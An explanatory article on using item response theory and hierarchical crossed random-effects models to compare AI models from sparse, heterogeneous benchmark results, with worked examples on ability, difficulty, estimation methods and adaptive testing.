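# Hierarchical and item-response models of AI evaluation results

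## Why analyse the results of many AI models and tasks together?

Item response models and hierarchical models are statistical methods for drawing conclusions from many test results at once. Psychologists and educational researchers developed them to score examinations, and AI researchers now use them to compare AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The test results come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with rules for scoring them. Each separately scored question or task is called an item. An evaluator runs an AI model on the items, counts the successes and usually publishes the result as a percentage.

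That percentage describes one AI model on one collection of tasks. People who consult evaluations mostly want to know whether one model is more capable than another, how a model would do on a task it hasn't been tested on, or how likely it is to complete a dangerous piece of work. Answering these questions requires results from other models on the same tasks and from the same model on other tasks.

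### A table that is mostly empty

The natural way to organise these results is in an evaluation matrix, a table with one row per AI model and one column per task. A task can be a single item, scored as a pass or a fail, or a whole benchmark, scored as a percentage. In practice the matrix is sparse, meaning that most of its cells are empty.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered the public scores of 188 AI models on 316 benchmarks as of May 2026. They found only 4,493 of the 59,408 possible scores, or 7.6%. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped the AI models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks remained, but still with only 23.3% of the possible scores. A larger collection has the same problem. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a community repository with results for 22,235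 AI models and 2,273 benchmarks. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined the repository's item-level results, which covered 165 AI models and 36 benchmarks. Evaluators had tested only 15% of the possible pairs of AI model and benchmark, and 59% of the pairs of AI models had no benchmark in common, which makes those AI models harder to compare.

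Many of the gaps exist because evaluations are expensive. Newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models inside a scaffold, the software that gives an AI model tools and turns its output into actions. An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and each step uses computing time. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine AI models on nine benchmarks, with one attempt at each task. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight attempts at each task, which would show how consistent the agents are, would cost about $320,000. The same article reports that running one agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning, costs between $7.80 and $2,829. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for one agent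 on eight benchmarks, and *EarlyEval* (2026) reports over $2,200 for the most expensive AI model on a single software-engineering benchmark. Few evaluators can afford to fill a whole row at these prices, let alone fill it again for every new scaffold.

Benchmarks also go out of use. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, meaning that the best AI models score near the ceiling and too close together for the benchmark to tell them apart. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks. Other benchmarks turn out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, was standard in announcements of new AI models until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Reviewers found defective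 tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined, all of which one of the company's AI models had failed to solve consistently. In addition, every frontier AI model the company probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for certain tasks, a sign that those tasks were in their training data.

AI models released after a benchmark is retired have no score on it, and the benchmark that replaces it starts without scores for older AI models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find in their data that developers often report newer AI models on different sets of benchmarks from older ones. Public scores are also plentiful for popular AI models on popular benchmarks but scarce for nearly all other combinations.

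The gaps in the results are related to what one wants to measure, so they can do more harm than random gaps, which would mostly reduce precision. Evaluators tend to keep their hardest and most expensive tests for the strongest AI models, and developers have an interest in publishing flattering results. The available results are not always comparable either. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because two groups used different evaluation software. Of the nine agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues chose, only two had earlier results for four or more of their AI models with the same scaffold.

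### A puzzle with three AI models

To see how gaps in the results affect an average, suppose there are two sets of 100 items each, one easy and one hard. AI model A has taken only the easy set, B only the hard set, and C both.

| AI model | Easy set | Hard set | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | not taken | 80% |
| B | not taken | 50% | 50% |
| C | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The averages don't show which model is most capable. They put A far ahead and B and C level, yet B passes nearly twice as many items as C on the hard set, the only set they share. C's average matches B's because half of it comes from easy items. A's lead over B is just as suspect, since the two have no items in common and A was not tested on any hard ones.

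A and B can be compared through C, which was tested on both sets. C's fall from 73% to 27% measures how much harder the hard set is. A beats C by 7 percentage points on easy items, and B beats C by 23 points on hard items. Whether this settles the order of A and B depends on whether a percentage point represents the same difference in ability on both sets, and on whether C's fall is typical. If C happens to be weak in the one subject that the hard set covers, its fall will overstate how much harder that set is, and B will be overrated.

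*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulates the same problem on a larger scale. In one simulation, eight imaginary security products faced six types of attack. A third of the results were missing, and a weak product was tested only on easy attacks while the best product was tested mostly on hard ones. Ranking the products by raw average gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order (1 would mean the same order), while an item response model recovered the true order exactly. In another simulation, which had no missing results, averages did just as well as the item response model. The failure of the averages is more informative than the item response model's perfect score, which was close to guaranteed because Kang generated the data from the same equations that the analysis then fitted. The perfect score is therefore no evidence about real AI models.

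### Log-odds, ability and difficulty

Percentages are awkward for comparisons because they bunch up near 0 and 100, so equal gains in percentage points can be improvements of very different size. An AI model that improves from 50% to 60% cuts its failures from 50 in 100 items to 40, while one that improves from 89% to 99% cuts them from 11 to 1.

The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. It stretches the ends of the percentage scale. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.4, 89% has 2.1 and 99% has 4.6, so going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. Unlike a difference in percentage points, a difference in log-odds can mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, so it makes sense to subtract one log-odds from another.

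Item response theory puts AI models and items on this one scale. It is a family of statistical models that give the chance of success as a function of ability and item properties. Ability, written θ, is the number that the statistical model assigns to an AI model to explain its successes. Difficulty, written b, is the ability at which an AI model has a 50% chance of passing the item, if guessing is ignored. In the simplest version, the log-odds of success is ability minus difficulty, so an AI model passes about 88% of the time when its ability is two units above an item's difficulty and about 12% of the time when it is two units below. Neither quantity is directly observable, so the fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best account for the filled cells. These estimates can then be used to calculate a chance of success for the empty cells.

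"Ability" is a technical term here, and using it doesn't assume that a single power drives all of an AI model's results. Whether one number can adequately summarise those results is an empirical question. The number is also relative. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, compares the scale to degrees Celsius. When the statistical model holds, differences in ability are meaningful, but the zero is a convention, so "twice as able" means nothing. A leaderboard rank carries even less information, because it gives the order of the AI models without the distances between them.

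### How much to borrow from other results

Every analysis of an evaluation matrix relies on an assumption, often unstated, about how much one AI model's results should inform the estimate for another. For example, suppose a new AI model has passed all three tasks it attempted of a certain kind, but AI models in general pass 40% of such tasks. The analyst has to decide how much the 40% should affect the estimate of the new model's pass rate.

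An analyst who considers the new AI model alone will estimate its success rate at 100%. This approach, called no pooling, preserves the differences between AI models but also treats chance results in a small sample as real. In complete pooling, the analyst lumps all AI models together and assigns 40% to each, which discards the differences that the evaluation was meant to find. Partial pooling moves the estimate from 100% towards 40%, by an amount that depends on the data. The shift is large with three attempts and close to zero with three hundred. It is also larger when AI models generally perform similarly on such tasks than when they differ widely.

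Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, built the software package *HiBayES* around this idea (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). They recommend it especially when data are scarce, with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They argue that "flat" statistical models, which share no information between groups of results, exaggerate differences and lead to overconfident conclusions. In their approach, a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another. Crossed random effects extend the same principle to AI models, items and test conditions, which can occur in any combination.

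Partial pooling reduces error across the whole group of AI models by pulling unusual results towards the group average, which can be a serious drawback in safety work. If the new AI model in the example really is exceptional, its estimate will be too close to the average until more results come in, and an exceptional AI model is the one that a safety evaluator most needs to notice. Analysts can reduce this error by pulling the estimate towards the average of a more suitable group, such as AI models of the same generation. The choice of group is a judgement, so readers of the estimate should be able to inspect it.

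### Why a risk model needs more than a ranking

A quantitative risk model estimates the expected harm from the use of an AI model. It divides a scenario into linked parts and estimates a number, called a risk-model parameter, for each. For a cyberattack, the parameters might be how many groups would try, how often they would try, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed with the AI model's help, and how much damage a complete attack would do. Some of these have to come from crime statistics or expert judgement. Evaluation results may help estimate the probabilities of success, because an analyst can make a probability depend on a key risk indicator, which is an observable measure such as a benchmark result.

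A ranking is no use for estimating risk, because one AI model can outrank another with success rates of 3% and 2%, or of 90% and 20%. A single percentage is better but can still mislead. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and an AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. It completes all five about 3% of the time. If the analyst is instead unsure of the model's ability, and its chance is equally likely to be 30% at every step or 70% at every step, the average chance per step is still 50%, but the probability of completing the attack is 8.5%, nearly three times as high. An analyst who used only the average would underestimate the risk in this case.

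Uncertainty matters for simple thresholds too. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety rule that treats 25% correct answers on a benchmark as the point of concern, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% dangerous. Small samples make such a rule even harder to apply, because five successes in twenty independent attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 50%. A risk model can instead use a posterior distribution, which is the range of values an unknown quantity could have, with their probabilities, after taking the data into account.

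### From school examinations to language benchmarks

The methods are much older than the AI models researchers now apply them to. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest item response model, which has one ability per person and one difficulty per question. In the United States, Frederic Lord developed the theory at the Educational Testing Service, a large producer of standardised examinations, and set it out with Melvin Novick in a 1968 textbook. Test designers had a problem much like the one in the puzzle above, because pupils sit different versions of an examination in different years and their scores still have to be comparable. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the people, the questions, and the examiners or the occasion. Crossed random-effects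 models of AI evaluations similarly estimate how much variation comes from the AI models, items and scaffolds.

Machine-learning researchers took up item response theory in the mid-2010s. The first applications treated classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, as the examinees and individual data points as the questions, or items. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied the theory to game-playing programs, with Atari games and games from a general video-game competition as the items. They warned that all such estimates depend on which AI systems and problems are included in the analysis. Kang traces the first use in language processing to work by John Lalor and colleagues in 2016. In 2021, Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues proposed leaderboards that estimate the ability of the AI models and the properties of the items together.

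Not all practices from human testing carry over to AI models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, argue for adopting the statistical methods but caution against giving AI models tests written for people, because a change that people would hardly notice, such as a new order of questions, can substantially alter an AI model's answers. AI models are, however, easier to test repeatedly. A person remembers a question they have already seen, whereas an evaluator with enough budget can put the same item to an AI model a hundred times in fresh sessions and measure the model's success rate on it directly.

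## How can ability and difficulty be estimated at the same time?

Item response models estimate ability and difficulty together. The analyst specifies how the two determine an AI model's chance of success on an item, then looks for the values of both that best account for all the results. Estimating either one first seems to require already knowing the other. A score of 50% indicates modest ability if the items were easy and high ability if they were hard, but the items count as hard only because able AI models failed them.

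### The Rasch model and the three AI models

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success is ability minus difficulty. Written as a chance, this is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of success rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% where ability θ equals the item's difficulty b. Every item has the same curve, shifted left if it is easy and right if it is hard. When two AI models take the same item, their log-odds of success differ by θ₁ − θ₂, whichever item it is, because the item's difficulty cancels out. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Stanford AIMS Lab presents it as the justification for comparing AI models that took different items, provided the Rasch model fits the data.

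The property is enough to solve the puzzle of the three AI models. A passed 80% of the easy set, B passed 50% of the hard set, and C passed 73% of the easy set and 27% of the hard set. For simplicity, we assume all items within a set are equally difficult. C's scores correspond to log-odds of 1 and −1, so the hard set is 2 units harder than the easy set. A's 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so A is 1.39 units above the easy set. B's 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, so B is level with the hard set and 2 units above the easy set. B's ability is therefore 0.61 units higher than A's, although B's raw score is 30 percentage points lower. We can also predict the missing scores, which are about 35% for A on the hard set and about 88% for B on the easy set.

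C makes this comparison possible. Without C, raising B's ability and the hard set's difficulty by five units each would not change the predictions for any test that took place, so the results would be compatible with any order of A and B. A group of items that both A and B had taken would link them just as well. The international school surveys PISA and TIMSS rely on such links, because each pupil answers only some of the questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, explain that if the subsets overlap enough, fitting all the results together automatically puts every item on one scale.

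The link also adds uncertainty. A log-odds estimated from n items with pass rate p has a standard error of 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.25 for A's score, 0.20 for B's and 0.23 for each of C's. Combining these, B's lead of 0.61 has a standard error of 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 1.50 and the chance that B is more able is about 91%. Half of the variance comes from C's two scores. The data also can't be used to check the result, because four scores determine four free quantities and would have fitted perfectly whatever their values. Scores from a second AI model on both sets would provide a check, since they should also show the hard set to be about 2 units harder.

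### Fixing the zero and the unit

The puzzle has three abilities and two difficulties but only four free quantities, because the predictions depend only on differences. Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists three ways to do so: make the abilities or the difficulties average zero, set one item's difficulty to zero, or use a prior distribution centred on zero. If the easy set's difficulty is zero, A, B and C have abilities of 1.39, 2.00 and 1.00. If the average ability is zero, they have abilities of −0.08, 0.54 and −0.46, with the same gaps between them.

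If zero is set at the average ability, each strong new AI model lowers the published ability estimates of all the others, even though those models haven't changed. Anchoring the scale to a fixed set of items avoids this.

The Rasch model fixes the unit of ability by making it worth one unit of log-odds on every item. Once items can differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the log-odds of success rise with ability, the unit becomes arbitrary as well. As Takayama and Shimizu (2026) write in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, predictions don't change if we subtract the same number from all abilities and difficulties, divide them by any positive number s, and multiply every discrimination by s. Fixing the scale therefore takes two conventions, such as giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Takayama and Shimizu also multiply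 discrimination by 1.702, a traditional constant that brings the curve close to one based on the normal distribution, so a discrimination of 1 in their results equals 1.702 in results that omit the constant.

### What further item parameters buy and cost

The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Near the middle of the curve, the chance of success rises by about 25 percentage points per unit of ability if the discrimination a is 1, and twice as fast if a is 2. An item with discrimination near zero hardly separates strong AI models from weak ones, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous. The extra parameter lets such items count for less.

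With discrimination included, the difference between two AI models in log-odds of passing an item is a(θ₁ − θ₂), so a unit of ability changes the log-odds more on items with higher discrimination. The curves of two items can also cross, so which item is harder can depend on the AI model. For example, one item might have discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 0, and another discrimination 2 and difficulty 0.5. An AI model of ability −1 passes the first item 38% of the time and the second 5% of the time, while one of ability 2 passes them 73% and 95% of the time.

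Unequal discrimination could even reverse the answer to the puzzle. If the hard items discriminated more than about 2.6 times as sharply as the easy ones, B's advantage over C would be smaller than A's, and A would be the more able model. The four scores can't rule this out.

Psychometricians disagree about whether to accept these drawbacks. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, followers of Rasch treat the model as a requirement for measurement and discard items that don't fit it, while others choose whichever model describes the data and object that discarding items loses information about which ones discriminate. The second position seems safer for AI evaluations, at least when the tasks were chosen to represent a danger, because removing tasks that don't fit the model changes what the evaluation covers.

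The three-parameter model adds a lower limit c, the chance that a very weak AI model succeeds anyway. On a question with four options it would be about 25%. The four-parameter model also adds an upper limit d, which is below 100% if even very strong AI models sometimes slip:

P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In AI benchmarks, a low upper limit may also reflect a wrong answer key. The table shows how each parameter affects an AI model's chance of success when its ability is 2 units below an item's difficulty, equal to it, and 2 units above it.

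| Statistical model | Example values | 2 below | Level | 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | (none) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Two-parameter | a = 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Three-parameter | a = 2, c = 0.25 | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| Four-parameter | a = 2, c = 0.25, d = 0.95 | 26% | 60% | 94% |

The limits c and d are hard to estimate, because c can be estimated only from weak AI models' results on hard items, and d only from strong AI models' results on easy items. Evaluators often skip these combinations. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted the four-parameter model to 12 AI models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, so they had at most twelve passes and fails per item from which to estimate four numbers. When they refitted the model to random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. But the refits used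 the same twelve AI models, so the correlations don't show whether a different twelve would have given similar values.

### When the raw score is enough

A leaderboard reduces an AI model's results to the number of items it passed. In the Rasch model, this count keeps all the information the results contain about the AI model's ability, as long as all the AI models took the same items. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

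The proof is short. Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let S be the total number of passes. Local independence is the assumption that results on different items are unrelated once ability is known. It allows us to multiply the chances for the separate items, so the probability of a whole pattern of passes and fails is

P(pattern) = exp(θS − Σyb) / Π(1 + exp(θ − b))

where Σ adds and Π multiplies over the items. To see what the pattern adds once S is known, divide this by the total probability of all patterns with S passes. The term exp(θS) and the whole denominator are common to those patterns, so they cancel:

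P(pattern, given S) = exp(−Σyb) / (sum of exp(−Σyb) over all patterns with S passes)

Among AI models with the same number of passes, the probability of any given pattern of passes and failures doesn't depend on ability, so the pattern can't be used to tell strong models from weak ones.

Suppose a test has two items, of difficulty 0 and 2. Under the Rasch model, 88% of the AI models that pass exactly one item pass the easy one, whatever their ability. Passing only the hard item is therefore not evidence of greater ability, and an AI model that does so gets the same ability estimate as one that passes only the easy item, which many people find odd. Passing only the hard item may still be a reason to doubt the statistical model, or to suspect that the item was in the training data.

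If the AI models took different items, the denominators differ and the raw score is no longer enough. This is why B and C could both average 50% in the puzzle and still differ in ability. The proof also fails when items differ in discrimination, because the exponent then contains θ multiplied by Σay, a score that weights each pass by the item's discrimination. With discriminations of 2 and 0.5, passing only the first item gives a weighted score of 2, and passing only the second gives 0.5. The first pattern becomes more likely relative to the second as ability rises, so which item a model passed is evidence about its ability. The weighted score is sufficient if the discriminations are known, but in practice the analyst must estimate them from the same results.

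Conversely, Stanford AIMS Lab proves that, among statistical models in which success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, the raw score is sufficient only in the Rasch model. Anyone who treats average accuracy as a complete summary of ability is therefore assuming something close to the Rasch model. Sang Truong and colleagues used this to look for faulty questions in nine benchmarks. They flagged items on which success correlated negatively with success on the others, as well as items that failed related checks. Human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid. Some were invalid because the grading software treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers. However, negative correlations conflict with any statistical model in which success depends on a single ability and becomes more likely as that ability rises, so this method can find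 bad items without showing that the good ones discriminate equally.

### Estimating everything from one table

The most direct way to fit the Rasch model is joint maximum likelihood, which chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. In practice one maximises the logarithm of that probability:

ℓ = Σ [y(θ − b) − ln(1 + exp(θ − b))]

The sum runs over only the filled cells of the evaluation matrix. Truong and Koyejo show that the slope of ℓ with respect to an AI model's ability is the model's actual number of passes minus the number expected under the current estimates. The procedure raises a model's estimated ability a little if the model has done better than expected, and lowers an item's estimated difficulty if the item has had more passes than expected.

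In the puzzle, all abilities and difficulties start at zero, so every expected pass rate is 50%. A has 80 passes and an expected 50, so A's ability rises. B and C have exactly the expected 50 and 100 passes, so their abilities don't change. The easy set has 153 passes in 200 attempts, so its difficulty falls, while the hard set has 77, so its difficulty rises. After this first round, A is ahead of B, as in the raw averages. In the second round, the hard set's higher difficulty lowers B's expected passes below 50, so B's ability starts to rise too. The adjustments stop when expected and actual passes match everywhere, and B is then 0.61 ahead of A.

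With discriminations, Takayama and Shimizu repeat three steps:

1. Hold the item parameters fixed and find the best ability for each AI model.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best discrimination and difficulty for each item.
3. Rescale everything to satisfy the two conventions for zero and unit.

The equations now multiply one unknown by another, so the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Running it from several starting points reduces this risk.

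One serious weakness of joint maximum likelihood is that it gives no finite ability estimate for an AI model that passed every item it took, because a higher ability always makes those results more probable. Likewise, it gives no finite difficulty estimate for an item that no AI model has passed. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) describes a remedy, limiting how large any estimate can become.

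The second weakness is that the estimates can be inconsistent, meaning they don't approach the true values as the data grow. If thousands of AI models take the two earlier items, of difficulty 0 and 2, those that pass both or neither receive infinite abilities and don't affect the difficulty estimates. Of those that pass exactly one, 88% pass the easy one. Joint estimation places the ability of every model in this group halfway between the two difficulties, where the expected number of passes is one. For a model at that midpoint to have an 88% chance of passing the easy item, half the gap between the items must be 2 units. The estimated gap is therefore 4, twice the true value. Testing more AI models won't correct it, because each one adds an unknown ability along with its two results.

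For a test of J items, joint estimation exaggerates difficulties by a factor of roughly J/(J − 1), or about 1% for 100 items. Truong and Koyejo therefore consider it adequate for benchmarks with more than 100 items. But abilities and difficulties enter the Rasch model symmetrically, so joint estimation exaggerates abilities when there are few AI models, even with many items. With five AI models, the gaps between their abilities come out about a quarter too large. Chen and colleagues report that the estimates become consistent when the numbers of items and AI models both grow, and that the error in the estimated chances of success shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller number. In AI evaluation, that is usually the number of AI models. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, obtained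 similar consistency even with many results missing.

Conditional maximum likelihood is one way to avoid the inconsistency, but it works only in the Rasch model. In that model, the pattern of results given the raw score doesn't depend on ability, so one can estimate the difficulties from the patterns alone. In the two-item example, the split of 88% to 12% gives a difficulty gap of 2 units, which is correct. The abilities are then estimated in a second step.

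Marginal maximum likelihood also works for the other item response models. It treats abilities as draws from a population distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over that distribution, so the number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of AI models. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. The first takes the current difficulties as given and computes a posterior distribution for each AI model's ability, normally over a grid of possible values. The second adjusts each item's difficulty until the expected number of passes, averaged over those distributions, equals the actual number. Repeating these steps never makes the observed results less probable. Once the estimates stop changing, the mean of each posterior distribution serves as the ability estimate.

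The difficulty estimates are consistent if the assumed distribution of ability is right. That assumption is harder to defend for AI models than for pupils, because evaluators choose which models to test and many are variants of one another. The abilities of a group of old, weak models and a few strong new ones don't look much like a normal distribution.

Bayesian estimation gives every unknown a prior distribution, including the difficulties and discriminations. The resulting joint posterior distribution has no simple formula, so the analyst draws samples from it. In the basic version, the computer starts from a set of values and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new values have a higher posterior probability. If they have a lower one, it accepts with a chance equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old, and otherwise keeps the current values.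 The analyst discards the early steps and treats the values at the remaining steps as a sample from the posterior distribution. For a simulated table of 100 AI models and 50 questions, Truong and Koyejo discarded 1,000 steps and kept every second one of the next 4,000.

We can use the sample to estimate almost any quantity of interest. For example, the probability that B is more able than A is roughly the fraction of draws in which B's ability is higher. In the puzzle, with weak priors, this fraction would be close to the 91% calculated above. The same draws also give a distribution for any predicted chance of success, and this distribution includes the uncertainty about difficulty.

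The priors need to be chosen carefully, especially for the strongest AI models. Suppose an AI model passes all ten items of a test, each of difficulty 0. With a normal prior centred on 0, its most probable ability is 1.6 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 2.6 if it is 2. The same results therefore give a predicted chance of passing an item of difficulty 3 of 20% under the first prior and 41% under the second. Priors can also hide a missing link. If C is removed from the puzzle and all abilities and difficulties have the same prior, the software will put A at about 0.7 and B at 0, although the results contain no evidence about their order.

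Sampling becomes slow with thousands of items. Variational inference replaces it with an optimisation problem. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) describes a common form, which approximates the posterior distribution with a separate normal distribution for each ability and each difficulty. It adjusts their means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximation is from the posterior. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Item Response Theory*, developed a version for large data sets. They applied it to five such data sets from cognitive science and education and reported that it was fast without losing accuracy.

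Separate distributions don't capture how two estimates depend on each other. In the puzzle, if the hard set is harder than it seems, B is also more able than it seems. An approximation that ignores such connections leaves out the uncertainty that comes from C, so the standard error of B's lead falls from 0.45 to 0.32 and the probability that B is more able rises from 91% to 97%. The estimates themselves hardly change, so comparing predictions wouldn't reveal this overconfidence. When Zhou and colleagues fitted their four-parameter model by maximum likelihood, sampling and two variational methods, the shares of results predicted correctly were within 1.5 percentage points of one another. Any of these methods may be good enough for a ranking, but a risk estimate depends on the width of the distribution, so sampling is worth the extra computing time wherever it is feasible.

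### Choosing informative items

Estimates of the item parameters also show which items are worth running next. In the two-parameter model, the information that an item provides about ability is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the AI model's chance of passing it. The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. In the Rasch model, where a is 1, an item is most informative at a 50% chance of success, with a value of 0.25. A hundred such items give a standard error of 0.20, as for B's score in the puzzle. At an 88% chance of success it takes about 240 items to reach the same precision, and at 98% almost 1,300.

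Higher discrimination helps only near the item's difficulty. Doubling it from 1 to 2 makes the item four times as informative for an AI model at that level, but about a third less informative for one 2 units away. Guessing also reduces information. Under Zhou and colleagues' four-parameter version of the formula, a four-option question at the AI model's own level provides 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25, so a hundred of them provide about as much information as sixty free-answer questions.

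Easy benchmarks separate good AI models poorly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares three models that score between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems. On one of the paper's own proof-writing tasks, the same three score 35%, 49% and 94%. The paper uses item information to measure how well a task separates models within a chosen range of ability, since a task that cannot separate the strongest models may still separate mid-range models well.

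Adaptive testing applies the formula one item at a time. The evaluator estimates the AI model's ability, runs the most informative remaining item, updates the estimate and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) simulates an AI model whose ability rises steadily during training, and finds that the most informative items of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, change drastically as the model improves, which makes a fixed short test a poor substitute for adaptive testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) discusses the same selection rule for safety benchmarks.

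The rule treats discriminations and difficulties as known. When they are estimated from only a few AI models, choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination tends to select those whose discrimination is overestimated, which makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is. A well-run adaptive test also gives both weak and strong AI models a pass rate near 50%, so only their ability estimates can be compared, not their raw pass rates.

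The rule has a further disadvantage for safety evaluations. An item that an AI model has a 1% chance of passing provides a twenty-fifth of the information of a well-matched one, so an adaptive test will almost never include it. Yet the hardest items may be the ones most like a dangerous task, and a pass on one of them would be important in itself. In the Rasch model, after a hundred well-matched items, one unexpected pass on such an item raises the ability estimate by only about 0.04 units, a fifth of its standard error. An evaluator who wants to detect such passes has to reserve part of the test for items that the formula would reject, and analyze those results separately.

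## How do crossed random effects separate the AI model from the task and the test conditions?

The Rasch model explains each result by one ability and one difficulty. An agent's result also depends on its scaffold, and perhaps on the wording of the prompt or the computing budget. Crossed random-effects models give each of these sources its own term on the log-odds scale and estimate how much of the variation in the evaluation matrix is due to each. An evaluator can then judge whether a lead on a leaderboard comes from the AI model or from the test conditions.

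### One term for each source of variation

Suppose several AI models attempt the same items with several scaffolds. The logistic mixed model for the results is

log-odds of success = β + uₘ + uᵢ + uₐ + uᵢₘ + uᵢₐ + uₘₐ

where β is the overall level and the other terms are departures from it. The table describes each term and gives an example value for one AI model attempting one item with one scaffold.

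| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| uₘ | The AI model's advantage across all items and scaffolds | 1.0 |
| uᵢ | How easy the item is for every AI model | −0.8 |
| uₐ | How much the scaffold helps every AI model | 0.3 |
| uᵢₘ | The AI model's particular strength on this item | 0.4 |
| uᵢₐ | How well the scaffold suits this item | −0.2 |
| uₘₐ | How well the scaffold suits this AI model | −0.5 |

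If β is −0.5, the first three terms bring the log-odds to 0, a 50% chance of success. The last three terms, called interactions, lower the log-odds to −0.3, a 43% chance. A scaffold that helps every AI model equally raises all the scores without changing their order, but an interaction between scaffold and AI model can reverse the order because the scaffold helps some models more than others.

The terms are random because the analyst treats the values of each kind as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance of that distribution is the variance component for that source. Chance in the single attempt adds another component. A logistic model is equivalent to adding random noise with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, to the log-odds and recording a pass whenever the total is above zero. If each combination of AI model, item and scaffold has only one attempt, the data can't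 separate this noise from a three-way interaction, so analysts usually combine the two.

Without the scaffold and the interactions, the equation becomes β + uₘ + uᵢ. This is the Rasch model, with ability θ = uₘ and difficulty b = −(β + uᵢ). Chen and colleagues point out that many item response models are special cases of mixed models. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes the traditional version, in which people's abilities come from a distribution but each item's difficulty is a separate fixed number. Bürkner (2019), in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*, prefers to pool both, so that difficulties also come from a distribution. An item that no AI model has passed then gets a high but finite difficulty, and the analyst can make predictions about new items of the same kind.

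Random terms suit conditions that represent a larger group. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking (2026)* treats items and prompt wordings as random because evaluators care about all the items and wordings they might have used. It treats AI models as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a larger population of models. Researchers who want to know how well a benchmark separates AI models in general treat the models as random too.

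### Nested and crossed conditions

Conditions are nested when each level of one belongs to a single level of another. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice (2026)* describes tests of agents that operate ordinary software. Each application has its own scenarios, each scenario has several configurations, and the agent makes several attempts at each configuration. The third scenario for a calendar is unrelated to the third scenario for an email program. But AI models are crossed with applications, because the same AI model can use both the calendar and the email program.

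An analyst who ignores the nesting of attempts within scenarios will be overconfident. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at each of 10 scenarios and passes half of the 200 attempts, and its true success rates on different scenarios have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of its average pass rate would be 3.5 points. If the average is meant to apply to other scenarios, the correct standard error is about 10 points, because the evaluator sampled only ten scenarios.

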